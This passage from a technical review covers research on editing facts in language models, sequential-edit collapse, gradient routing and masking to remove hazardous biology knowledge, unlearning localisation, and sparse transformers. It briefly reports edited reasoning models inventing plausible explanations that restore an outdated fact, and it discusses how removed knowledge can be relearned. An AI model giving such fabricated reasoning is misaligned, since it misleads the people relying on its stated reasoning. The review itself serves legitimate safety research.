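| SCR, single facts | 85.0 | 84.0 | 15.5 | 41.9 |
| SCR, in sequence | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

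Some of the failures reflect weak reasoning more than weak editing, since the model got fewer than half of the consequences right even with the new fact in its prompt. ROME's single edits succeeded less often than SCR, but the ratio between the first and last columns is about the same for both. A successful ROME edit may therefore spread nearly as well as a fact in the prompt. AlphaEdit's edits clearly spread less. This may be partly because AlphaEdit restricts its edits to directions that other facts hardly use, though Ren and colleagues didn't test this.

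Editing a reasoning model could make it produce the right next word, but its written reasoning often returned to the outdated fact. Sometimes the reasoning included a made-up but plausible explanation that kept the argument consistent.

### Negation and true-or-false questions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used much simpler tests in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, because drawing a conclusion takes an extra step of reasoning. They applied nine locate-then-edit methods to Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. One edit changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. They then prompted the model with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". Many continuations would be acceptable, but "English" contradicts the edit.

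The table shows how often Llama-3-8B gave the edit's new answer after AlphaEdit. Ideally, the first column would be near 100% and the second near zero.

| Dataset | Prompt ending in "is" | Prompt ending in "is not" |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% |
| ZsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4% | 4.2% |

They also reversed the test by editing the model with "is not English" and then asking what her mother language is. In 83.0% of cases on Multi-CounterFact, the model gave the answer the edit was meant to exclude.

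The design of these editors makes such errors likely. They change the model's activations at the last token of the subject, here the end of "Darrieux", and those activations can't depend on whether the next words are "is" or "is not". The edit therefore adds the same push towards "English" in both cases, and only later processing can account for "not".

Liu and colleagues write that all nine methods collapse entirely on all four datasets, but their figures for Wiki-Counterfact don't support that. On that dataset, no method made Llama-3-8B give the new answer to more than 8.2% of negated prompts. On a looser measure, which counts a failure whenever the new answer is more probable than the old one, the failure rate was 76% to 81%. The negation results also lack scores for the unedited models. If an intact model often follows "is not" with the answer that the sentence excludes, the edits didn't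 cause all the failures.

In their second test, Liu and colleagues asked the models whether a statement such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true. After MEMIT edits from Multi-CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B completed 93.4% of the original prompts with the new answer but classified only 37.3% of the matching statements as true. For Llama-3-8B the figures were 98.2% and 64.6%. The scoring exaggerates the gap somewhat because they left out statements that the model classified as true both before and after the edit, but kept those that it classified as true before and false afterwards.

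### Writing an answer and choosing one

Many studies of editing score answers by teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the correct beginning of the answer at each step. Suppose the question is who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene, and the right answer is "John Russell Hind". The test gives the model "John" and checks whether it predicts "Russell", then gives it "John Russell" and checks for "Hind". A model that would have begun with "Aubert" can still get partial credit.

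Liu and colleagues report that in 2025 a group led by Wanli Yang removed this help and let models answer freely. Some editing methods then performed far worse. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, using 1,000 ZsRE facts in Llama-3-8B. They also gave the model a multiple-choice test between its original answer and the new one, in some versions with "uncertain" as a third option.

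| Test | No edit | AlphaEdit | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the new answer, with teacher forcing | 45.7% | 96.2% | 93.6% | 89.9% |
| Writes the new answer, without it | 18.1% | 78.0% | 72.5% | 58.5% |
| Chooses the new answer | 33.7% | 79.4% | 41.9% | 37.3% |
| Chooses it after reading a passage that supports the old answer | 14.0% | 5.9% | 15.9% | 14.5% |

RLEdit and UltraEdit often made the model write the new answer but hardly changed which answer it chose on a multiple-choice test. Gu and colleagues call this surface compliance and conclude that the model imitates the target without replacing its old memory. AlphaEdit did much better on the test, but a single passage supporting the old answer undid nearly all of its effect.

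They also tested whether edited facts could be edited again, changing the same 1,000 facts to false answers in a second round and back in a third. After the third round, the model chose the right answer 56.8% of the time with AlphaEdit, down from 79.4% after the first. With RLEdit, the figure fell from 41.9% to 27.8%, below that of the unedited model.

Unedited models are also inconsistent between formats, so multiple-choice questions don't necessarily show what a model remembers better than written answers do. Gu and colleagues kept only facts for which the unedited model gave a stable answer, yet that model still chose the other option about a third of the time. Still, the experiment shows that an edit can change the weights enough to alter a written answer while leaving much of the information behind the multiple-choice answer untouched.

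### What else should change?

Researchers can judge whether an edit spread too little or too far only if they know what should have changed. Peter Hase and colleagues argued in 2024 that often nobody has specified this.

The edit "The Space Needle is in Paris" doesn't determine which related facts should change. If workers took the tower apart and rebuilt it in Paris, then it stood in Seattle in 1990 and Seattle's skyline has changed. If it had always been in Paris, old photographs showing it in Seattle need another explanation. If "the Space Needle" now names a different building, its height and architect may change as well. Since the fact is invented, nobody can look up which of these is true.

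Low portability scores on invented facts may partly measure disagreement about which consequences should follow. Edits based on real events are easier to judge, because people know what followed from those events. The objection also has little force against the negation results, because if Darrieux's mother tongue is English, it can't also be something other than English, however somebody interprets the claim.

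### Damage from many edits

Keeping a model up to date would require editing it repeatedly, and many methods fail when used this way. When Ren and colleagues made edits in sequence, ROME's scores on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B fell to almost zero. The model also lost abilities unrelated to the edits. Its accuracy on mathematical reasoning fell by 2.7 points on average after 10 ROME edits and to nearly zero after 100. After 10 MEND edits, it was zero.

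AlphaEdit was an exception. After 100 edits, the model's accuracy in mathematics was still close to the original's. But its score on unrelated questions fell from 15.5 to 8.0 out of 100 over the full sequence of edits. That is a serious loss, though the unedited model's score was also low.

Longer sequences can ruin a model without any sign of it in the usual editing scores. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 CounterFact edits in two models and tested them on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Three of five pairings of a model with an editing method fell to about the 25% expected from guessing:

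- AlphaEdit in Qwen2.5-7B, with 27.5%
- MEMIT in Mistral-7B, with 24.3%
- an aggressive setting of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, in Mistral-7B, with 21.3%

MEMIT lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score only from 62.8% to 60.5%, so the outcome depends on the combination of model and method. Throughout these runs, edit success stayed at a perfect 1.00 and the locality scores looked normal. CounterFact only compares the probabilities of the new and old answers, so a model can pass even after losing the ability to answer ordinary questions.

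This is a preprint by a single researcher. To save time, Anand used 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000 to estimate which directions existing knowledge uses. This may have put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because its protection depends on that estimate and a poorer one could leave more of the model unprotected. But MEMIT used the same estimate and left Qwen2.5-7B largely intact.

Anand also ran what amounts to a lesion study of MEMIT's edits, which changed weights in five layers of Qwen2.5-7B. He measured how the edits affected the model's handling of documents that contradict information stored in its weights, then applied different subsets of the five layers' changes to the original model. Any one layer's change had almost no effect alone, but removing any one from the full set undid about half of the effect. The harm came from the layers in combination, so testing each layer's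 change alone would have missed it.

### Why small changes might do large harm

Ren and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. They recorded a layer's output vectors for *n* inputs and found the directions in which those vectors vary. The outputs vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. For direction *k*, a number called the singular value, σₖ, measures the variation, and the typical size of the signal is σₖ/√*n*. If an edit shifts the output by *c*ₖ in that direction, the relative change is

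*R*ₖ = √*n* · |*c*ₖ| / σₖ

Suppose *n* is 10,000, so that √*n* is 100, and an edit shifts the output by 0.03 in each of two directions.

| Direction | σ | Typical signal | Shift | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 300 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Weak | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 10 |

The shift is 1% of the usual signal in the strong direction but ten times that signal's usual size in the weak one. If successive edits all push the same way, *R* grows in proportion to their number. In layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the singular values ranged from 302.6 down to about 0.0000076. Rounding error may account for some of the smallest values, but the spread is clearly very wide.

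A large *R* doesn't prove harm, because the model may not use the weak directions for anything. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this and present their theory as a hypothesis. As evidence, they report that reliability fell as *R* rose, with rank correlations of −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME. But *R* rises and performance falls as edits accumulate, so the two would correlate even if neither caused the other. They found no reliable correlation for AlphaEdit.

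Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, instead blame damage to the strong directions of the model's weight matrices. They added random changes of equal size to different groups of directions in the MLP weight matrices of Llama-3-8B. Changes to the strongest directions sharply lowered scores on GLUE, a set of short language tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, while changes to the weakest had little or no effect.

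They then made 2,000 MEMIT edits in rounds of 100. Editing success and GLUE scores held steady at first, declined quickly after round 10 and had almost completely collapsed by round 20. By then the strongest directions had rotated nearly 90 degrees from the originals.

One theory concerns a layer's outputs and the other its weights, so they are not direct opposites. Still, the result for weak directions is a reason to doubt that a large relative change matters by itself. Zhang and colleagues have the better evidence because they deliberately damaged each group of directions and measured the effect, while Ren and colleagues mainly observed correlations.

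### Editors that last longer

If collapse comes from disturbing the strong directions, an editing method could avoid them. Zhang and colleagues built REVIVE, a filter that works with existing methods and removes any part of a weight change that reads from or writes to those directions. MEMIT alone degraded rapidly on ZsRE, but with the filter it still had a success rate of 83.5% in Llama-3-8B after 10,000 edits. They also tested REVIVE on sequences of up to 20,000 edits.

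Other editors get their stability from lifelong normalisation. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, explain why it helps. For each edit, these methods calculate a gradient, which indicates how the layer's output should change. They then rescale every entry *z* of that gradient using its running mean *m* and standard deviation *s* over the edits so far:

*z*′ = (*z* − *m*) / *s*

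If an entry has averaged 5 with a standard deviation of 2, a new value of 9 becomes (9 − 5) / 2 = 2. Subtracting the mean removes what the edits have in common, which would otherwise push the weights the same way every time, and leaves what is specific to the current fact. Under several assumptions, Ma and colleagues prove that the weight changes stay limited in size and that unrelated edits interfere less and less. The estimates of the mean *m* and standard deviation *s* also improve as edits accumulate, so early edits make later ones work better.

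Their own editor, StableEdit, refines the earlier UltraEdit by making some practice edits first and correcting for correlations between entries. The table shows scores in Llama-3-8B after 20,000 ZsRE edits.

| Method | Original question | Reworded | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 36.8% | 35.8% | 38.9% |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 86.1% | 81.2% | 26.3% |
| UltraEdit | 90.1% | 87.4% | 49.5% |
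| StableEdit | 90.6% | 88.4% | 48.2% |

After 500,000 edits from another dataset, WikiBigEdit, StableEdit still scored 72.4% on the original questions and 66.9% on reworded ones. These results show that a long sequence of weight edits need not wreck a model. They are weaker evidence that the edits changed the model's knowledge.

The scores probably depend on teacher forcing. UltraEdit's 90.1% is close to the 89.9% that Gu and colleagues measured with teacher forcing, and far from the 58.5% they measured without it.

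The score for unrelated questions rose from 38.9% to nearly 50%, so the edits changed the model's behaviour beyond their targets. The model may have learned the format of the test from thousands of edits with short answers.

The tests of general ability were also narrow. Ma and colleagues checked five GLUE tasks over the first 30,000 edits, and Zhang and colleagues also relied mainly on GLUE. These tasks require short judgments about sentences and don't test mathematics or long answers, so they could miss effects as large as ROME's on mathematics.

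Finally, the edits barely carry over to questions that combine several facts. After about 20,000 WikiBigEdit edits to Mistral-7B with StableEdit, success was 78.9% on the original questions but only 37.2% on the combined ones. Without normalisation, the same method scored 39.1% and 29.9%. Wherever Ma and colleagues report scores for both this version and an unedited model, the two are almost identical, so removing normalisation seems to have stopped the edits from having any effect. If so, the edits raised success by about 40 points on the original questions and about 7 on the combined ones.

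An editing method may be stable partly because it changes the model less deeply. In Gu and colleagues' multiple-choice test, RLEdit and UltraEdit, which both use normalisation, hardly changed the model's choices. AlphaEdit changed them far more, but it also disturbed unrelated answers more, and scores on general benchmarks fell as its edits accumulated. Three methods in one model are too few to establish a rule.

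### Keeping new facts outside the weights

SCR doesn't change the model's weights, so it avoids the risk of damaging them. It also outperformed the methods that edit weights on sets of facts about whole events, where AlphaEdit did badly. Its score on unrelated questions matched the unedited model's, and its performance didn't decline as new facts accumulated.

The main drawback of retrieval is that it's slower, because the system has to search its store and process a longer prompt for every question, while an edited model answers as fast as the original. Retrieval also leaves the old fact in the weights, so it can't help somebody who wants to remove information from a model.

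Combining retrieval with edited weights may be worse than using retrieval alone. Anand tested this with a small collection of documents, asking only about facts he hadn't edited. For each question, the model received a correct document, an outdated one and one written to mislead. Unedited Qwen2.5-7B answered 59.2% of the questions correctly. After 1,000 edits, it answered 45.4% correctly with MEMIT and 47.1% with a gentle setting of LoRA.

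The test is deliberately harsh, since most real searches don't return a misleading document every time. But the edits also did harm in Anand's main experiment, which set the model's remembered answer against a single document. The model's confidence became clearly worse at separating good decisions from bad ones, while random weight changes of matching size had almost no effect. The gentle LoRA model also became much worse at predicting ordinary text, but its MMLU score was the same as the unedited model's, so a test of general knowledge would not have detected this damage.

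### How separately a model stores its facts

Edits often change one statement without changing others that logically belong with it, and they damage facts and abilities that have no logical connection to the edited fact. These results don't fit a model that stores each fact in its own entry, where an edit would change the fact under every wording and affect nothing else. They also don't fit a model that keeps a connected set of beliefs, where an edit would change whatever follows from the fact as well.

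The way models learn may explain why editing one fact can leave related facts unchanged. Their training text states many times, in many forms, that the Space Needle is in Seattle, that it is in the United States and that Seattle has a famous tower. A model can learn each of these statements separately, without deriving one from another, so changing the weights behind one need not change the others.

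Failed edits are only indirect evidence about how a network stores facts, because an edit can override a fact without replacing it. Other ways of changing the weights, such as training on many consequences of a fact at once, might change many more of the network's related answers.

The damage to other abilities is better evidence that facts share weights with everything else, because editing facts changed performance on other tasks. Yet a model can take many edits with little damage. MEMIT ruined Llama-3-8B within 2,000 edits, while editors with normalisation made 30,000 and left its GLUE scores nearly unchanged. The harm from an edit therefore depends heavily on the directions in which the editor changes the weights, so collapse under one method doesn't show how tightly facts are packed together in the model.

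## Networks trained so that a part can be removed cleanly

When researchers trace a fact in an ordinary network, they can't check the result, because nobody knows where the fact is stored. Even if two localisation methods agree, both may be wrong. Some researchers therefore set the location themselves during training, by controlling which data updates which weights.

### Gradient routing

Ordinary training lets every example change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, used masks to send the updates from chosen data to chosen parts of a network. Let *a* be a neuron's activation, and let *m* be a number that the researchers set for each piece of text. In the calculation, they replace *a* with

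*m* · *a* + (1 − *m*) · stop(*a*)

Here stop(*a*) has the same value as *a*, but the training program treats it as a constant. The expression always equals *a*, so the mask doesn't change the model's predictions. It changes only the gradient, which is multiplied by *m* before it reaches the weights that produced *a*. If *m* is 1, those weights learn from the text as usual, and if *m* is 0, they learn nothing from it through this neuron.

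In a simple test, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuild the pictures from them. They sent the training updates from digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and those from 5–9 to the other 16, and penalized unnecessary activity. They then trained a separate decoder to rebuild every digit from the second 16 numbers alone. It succeeded with 5–9 but gave nearly the same output for every picture of 0–4. A network trained on only one group can rebuild the other group well, so differences between the digits don't explain the split.

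To remove a topic from a language model, they followed three steps:

1. *Expand.* Add extra neurons to some of the MLP layers.
2. *Route.* Train the model from scratch, but for selected words in texts on the topic, reduce or even reverse learning in the original neurons.
3. *Ablate.* Delete the extra neurons, then train very briefly on other texts to repair the damage.

One test of routing used a 28-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories, and the aim was to remove what the model learned from stories that mention forests or trees. When every such story was labelled, leaving those stories out of training worked better than routing. When only some were labelled, routing removed more than leaving out the labelled ones did, even after the models were retrained on 64 forest stories. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and this effect grew with the amount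 of data routed.

The deletion was less clean in a model with 700 million weights. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the model's prediction error (its loss) by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the lesion was not selective. The damage became selective only after 32 steps of training on ordinary text. Even after further training on two of the biology texts, the loss was still 0.182 above its original value on biology, compared with 0.032 on ordinary text. These neurons had taken part in every prediction during training, so the rest of the model had probably come to depend on them.

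### Why incomplete labels can be enough

Cloud and colleagues found that routing some of the data also localised related data they had not routed, which they call absorption. In another model, they routed the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. After training, that entry also favoured "Oregon", "Sacramento" and "Los".

They suggest that once the chosen neurons have learned something about forests, these neurons also help predict the unlabelled forest stories, which leaves less error for other neurons to learn from. Results from a competing design support this explanation. That design gave forest stories their own sub-network, which took no part in processing unlabelled stories, and removing the sub-network worked only when every forest story had a label.

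Absorption also worked for behaviour. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to reach two kinds of square on a small grid, with a separate module for each kind. When they could see in only 5% of cases which kind the agent had reached, the module for the desired squares did about as well as other methods that had six times as much information.

### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) changed the method so that the rest of the model would not depend on the part to be deleted. They trained a 254-million-weight model on Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. They treated three kinds of text differently.

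| Text | Weights used to predict it | Weights it updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Biology weights |
| Labelled as other topics | All except the biology weights | All except the biology weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The second row amounts to lesioning the model during training, which forces the remaining weights to work without the lesioned ones. The masks also act directly on the weights, whereas Cloud and colleagues masked activations, which still let routed text change some weights outside the chosen part, including the matrix *W*ₒᵤₜ.

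After training, Shilov and colleagues set the biology weights to zero and expressed the damage as a compute penalty. A 5% penalty means that an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 5% less computation. The table compares their method with filtering, which leaves articles out of the training data.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
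| Filter out biology | about 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter out related topics too | about 95% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The penalties are negative because the filtered models used the saved computation to train on more articles about general topics. Selective masking removed the most biology knowledge, but it did far more damage in neighbouring subjects than filtering out only biology articles. Some of that damage may be unavoidable, since medicine depends on biology.

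To test how well the method tolerates missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed Spanish. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This percentage, called leakage, stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. Filtering would have 100% leakage by definition, because the model learns normally from every text that the filter misses.

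Leakage fell as the models grew, though the models ranged only from 8 million to 64 million weights. Tests of the gradients also supported absorption. Without any masks, Spanish text changed the Spanish weights much more than English text did.

### How much retraining brings the knowledge back

If a method has only hidden a fact, retraining should bring it back quickly. Shilov and colleagues retrained the Wikipedia models on a mix of biology and other articles until the models predicted biology as well as one that had never lost it.

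| Method | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filter out related topics too | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

RMU trains a finished model to scramble its internal response to unwanted text. Selective masking withstood seven times as much retraining as RMU, about as much as never showing the model biology. It did slightly better than the weaker filter, partly because the masked model was weaker in general. Compared with a filtered model of equal general ability, the masked model relearned biology at about the same rate, though faster at first, so some of its biology knowledge was easier to restore.

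The model had also learned biology poorly before the deletion. Its compute penalty on the subject was already 85%, so most of the deficit came from poor learning rather than the lesion. A looser version, with 256 reserved neurons and some weights that all texts could update, learned biology much better. Its penalty was 30% before the deletion and 88% after, which is better evidence that a small lesion can remove a working ability.

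Both penalties are based on prediction error in small models, which were too weak to test directly for dangerous skills. Shilov and colleagues expect that someone could still supply the missing knowledge in a prompt.

### Planting facts to test localisation

Researchers can use similar masks to plant facts in known weights and then test whether other methods locate them. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) did this in *LACUNA* with the email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers of invented people. They divided 1,200 of these people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights in models of 1 and 7 billion weights. Training on text about a group updated only that group's weights, while training on ordinary text updated all the model's weights. The aim was to make the models forget three of the groups and remember the other three.

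Neither model memorised the details reliably when each group had 1% or 2% of the weights, and even with 5% they memorised less than models that could use every weight. Results were similar whether the 5% was made up of single weights scattered throughout the network or of whole neurons and attention heads. A network can therefore store facts in an arbitrary set of weights that doesn't correspond to natural components such as neurons or attention heads.

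Boglioni and colleagues then applied unlearning methods and scored each weight by how much the method had changed it, or by how far the change had reversed the planting. They measured precision as the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight scores higher than a randomly chosen other weight, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect localisation gives 1. AlphaEdit, the editor that protects existing facts, got 0.500. MemFlex, which uses gradients to choose where to act, got 0.500 or 0.501, and SimNPO, which may change any weight, got between 0.512 and 0.516. An oracle that was given the true locations got about 0.91.

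These scores are evidence against treating successful forgetting as proof of accurate localisation. SimNPO cut the share of email tokens that the smaller model reproduced correctly to 17.7%, while barely favouring the planted weights. But the test disadvantages methods that search for layers or neurons, because the planted weights are scattered at random and no layer or neuron is the right answer. For AlphaEdit, Boglioni and colleagues also used the layers that earlier work had recommended instead of tracing the facts. The near-chance scores therefore don't show that these methods would miss facts that an ordinary model had concentrated in one place.

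Precise unlearning seemed to last longer. The researchers trained the models to answer questions about other people, then asked about the forgotten ones up to 200 times each. The oracle's model revealed the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO resisted the attack equally well for phone and licence numbers. In the larger model, however, SimNPO lowered scores on the academic test MMLU by 25 to 31 points, compared with at most 1.5 for the oracle.

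It isn't clear that the oracle's advantage came from the location. The oracle used a different training objective from SimNPO and changed far fewer weights, and the comparison had no control that changed an equal number of random weights.

### Knowing the place and still choosing wrongly

Hase and colleagues found that tracing where a fact was stored did not predict where to edit it, but their traces may have been wrong. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) removed that doubt by planting invented facts in Qwen2.5-7B through either the model's own weights or the added weights of a LoRA adapter. Their localisation score identified which set of weights had been used almost perfectly, with a precision of 0.981 on the same scale as before.

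The researchers then made the model forget 36 facts, once by changing about 6 million of its own weights and once by changing a similar number in an adapter. Changing the adapter gave the better balance between forgetting and preserving ability for 35 of the 36 facts. The place where a fact was stored was also the better place to intervene for only 17 facts, about as many as expected by chance.

This is strong evidence that knowing a fact's location accurately need not help, but it comes from a comparison of only two options, one of which worked better almost regardless of where the fact was. If an adapter is simply easier to train, the result provides little evidence about choosing between two layers or two sets of neurons.

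Qian and colleagues compared ten ways of choosing which MLP neurons' outgoing weights to change, using a set of questions about fictitious authors. With both training objectives used in this comparison, random choice beat seven of the other nine methods, including two meant to locate where knowledge is stored. On the LACUNA models, random choice came ninth or last, but the ranking of the other methods depended on the objective. When only the objective changed, one method fell from first to eighth and another rose from eighth to second.

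The methods that beat random choice on LACUNA probably found neurons whose weights were useful to change for some reason other than storing the planted facts. The weights that store those facts are scattered so evenly that nearly every neuron has about the same share. Qian and colleagues conclude that localisation can inform the choice of neurons but isn't enough on its own. They propose estimating the effect of the actual update instead, though their own method also did worse than several others under a third objective.

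### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a study from OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the number of connections in a model so that a single function could less easily spread over many components. They did not assign functions to particular places. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, and they gradually tightened the limit. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

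The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they mean-ablated as many parts as possible while keeping the loss at or below a target, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The remaining connections form the task's circuit.

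Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. Ablating everything outside a circuit preserved the behaviour, and ablating only the circuit severely impaired it, so the circuits were sufficient and necessary.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

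Another circuit computes how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. The average falls in a long list, so the model should sometimes fail to close the outer list. Ablation alone could not have provided this prediction. Gao and colleagues confirmed the failure and also found it in dense models of similar ability.

Small circuits can share parts, so they are evidence of localisation but not of functional modularity. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections, but the task uses only nine of them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the remaining weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models, but notes that one weight can take part in many circuits.

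Sparsity also makes models less capable. With the total size fixed, removing more connections made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller and predictions better, but Gao and colleagues could not scale this beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They describe the models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

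### Separation as a product of training

A model can be trained so that deleting chosen weights removes most of its knowledge of a topic or a set of facts. Researchers have shown this only in fairly small models or with invented facts, and each method took extra computation, reduced the model's general ability or made it learn the separated material less well.

Each of these methods adds a pressure that ordinary training lacks, so the results don't show that ordinary training separates abilities in the same way. The dense models in Gao and colleagues' comparison had much larger circuits, and Béna and Goodman found that even divided wiring led to specialisation only under tight constraints. A mixture-of-experts model is already divided into parts, but what each expert learns depends on a router that is not normally trained to keep topics apart.

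The costs don't prove that ordinary models store every subject in shared neurons, either. A model with 64 reserved neurons per layer may learn biology badly because that is too few, even if biology would have had its own neurons in an ordinary model. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories in dense models may not be very localised, and suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights from the start. To do that, developers have to decide what they may later want to remove, and label at least some of it, before the model learns it.
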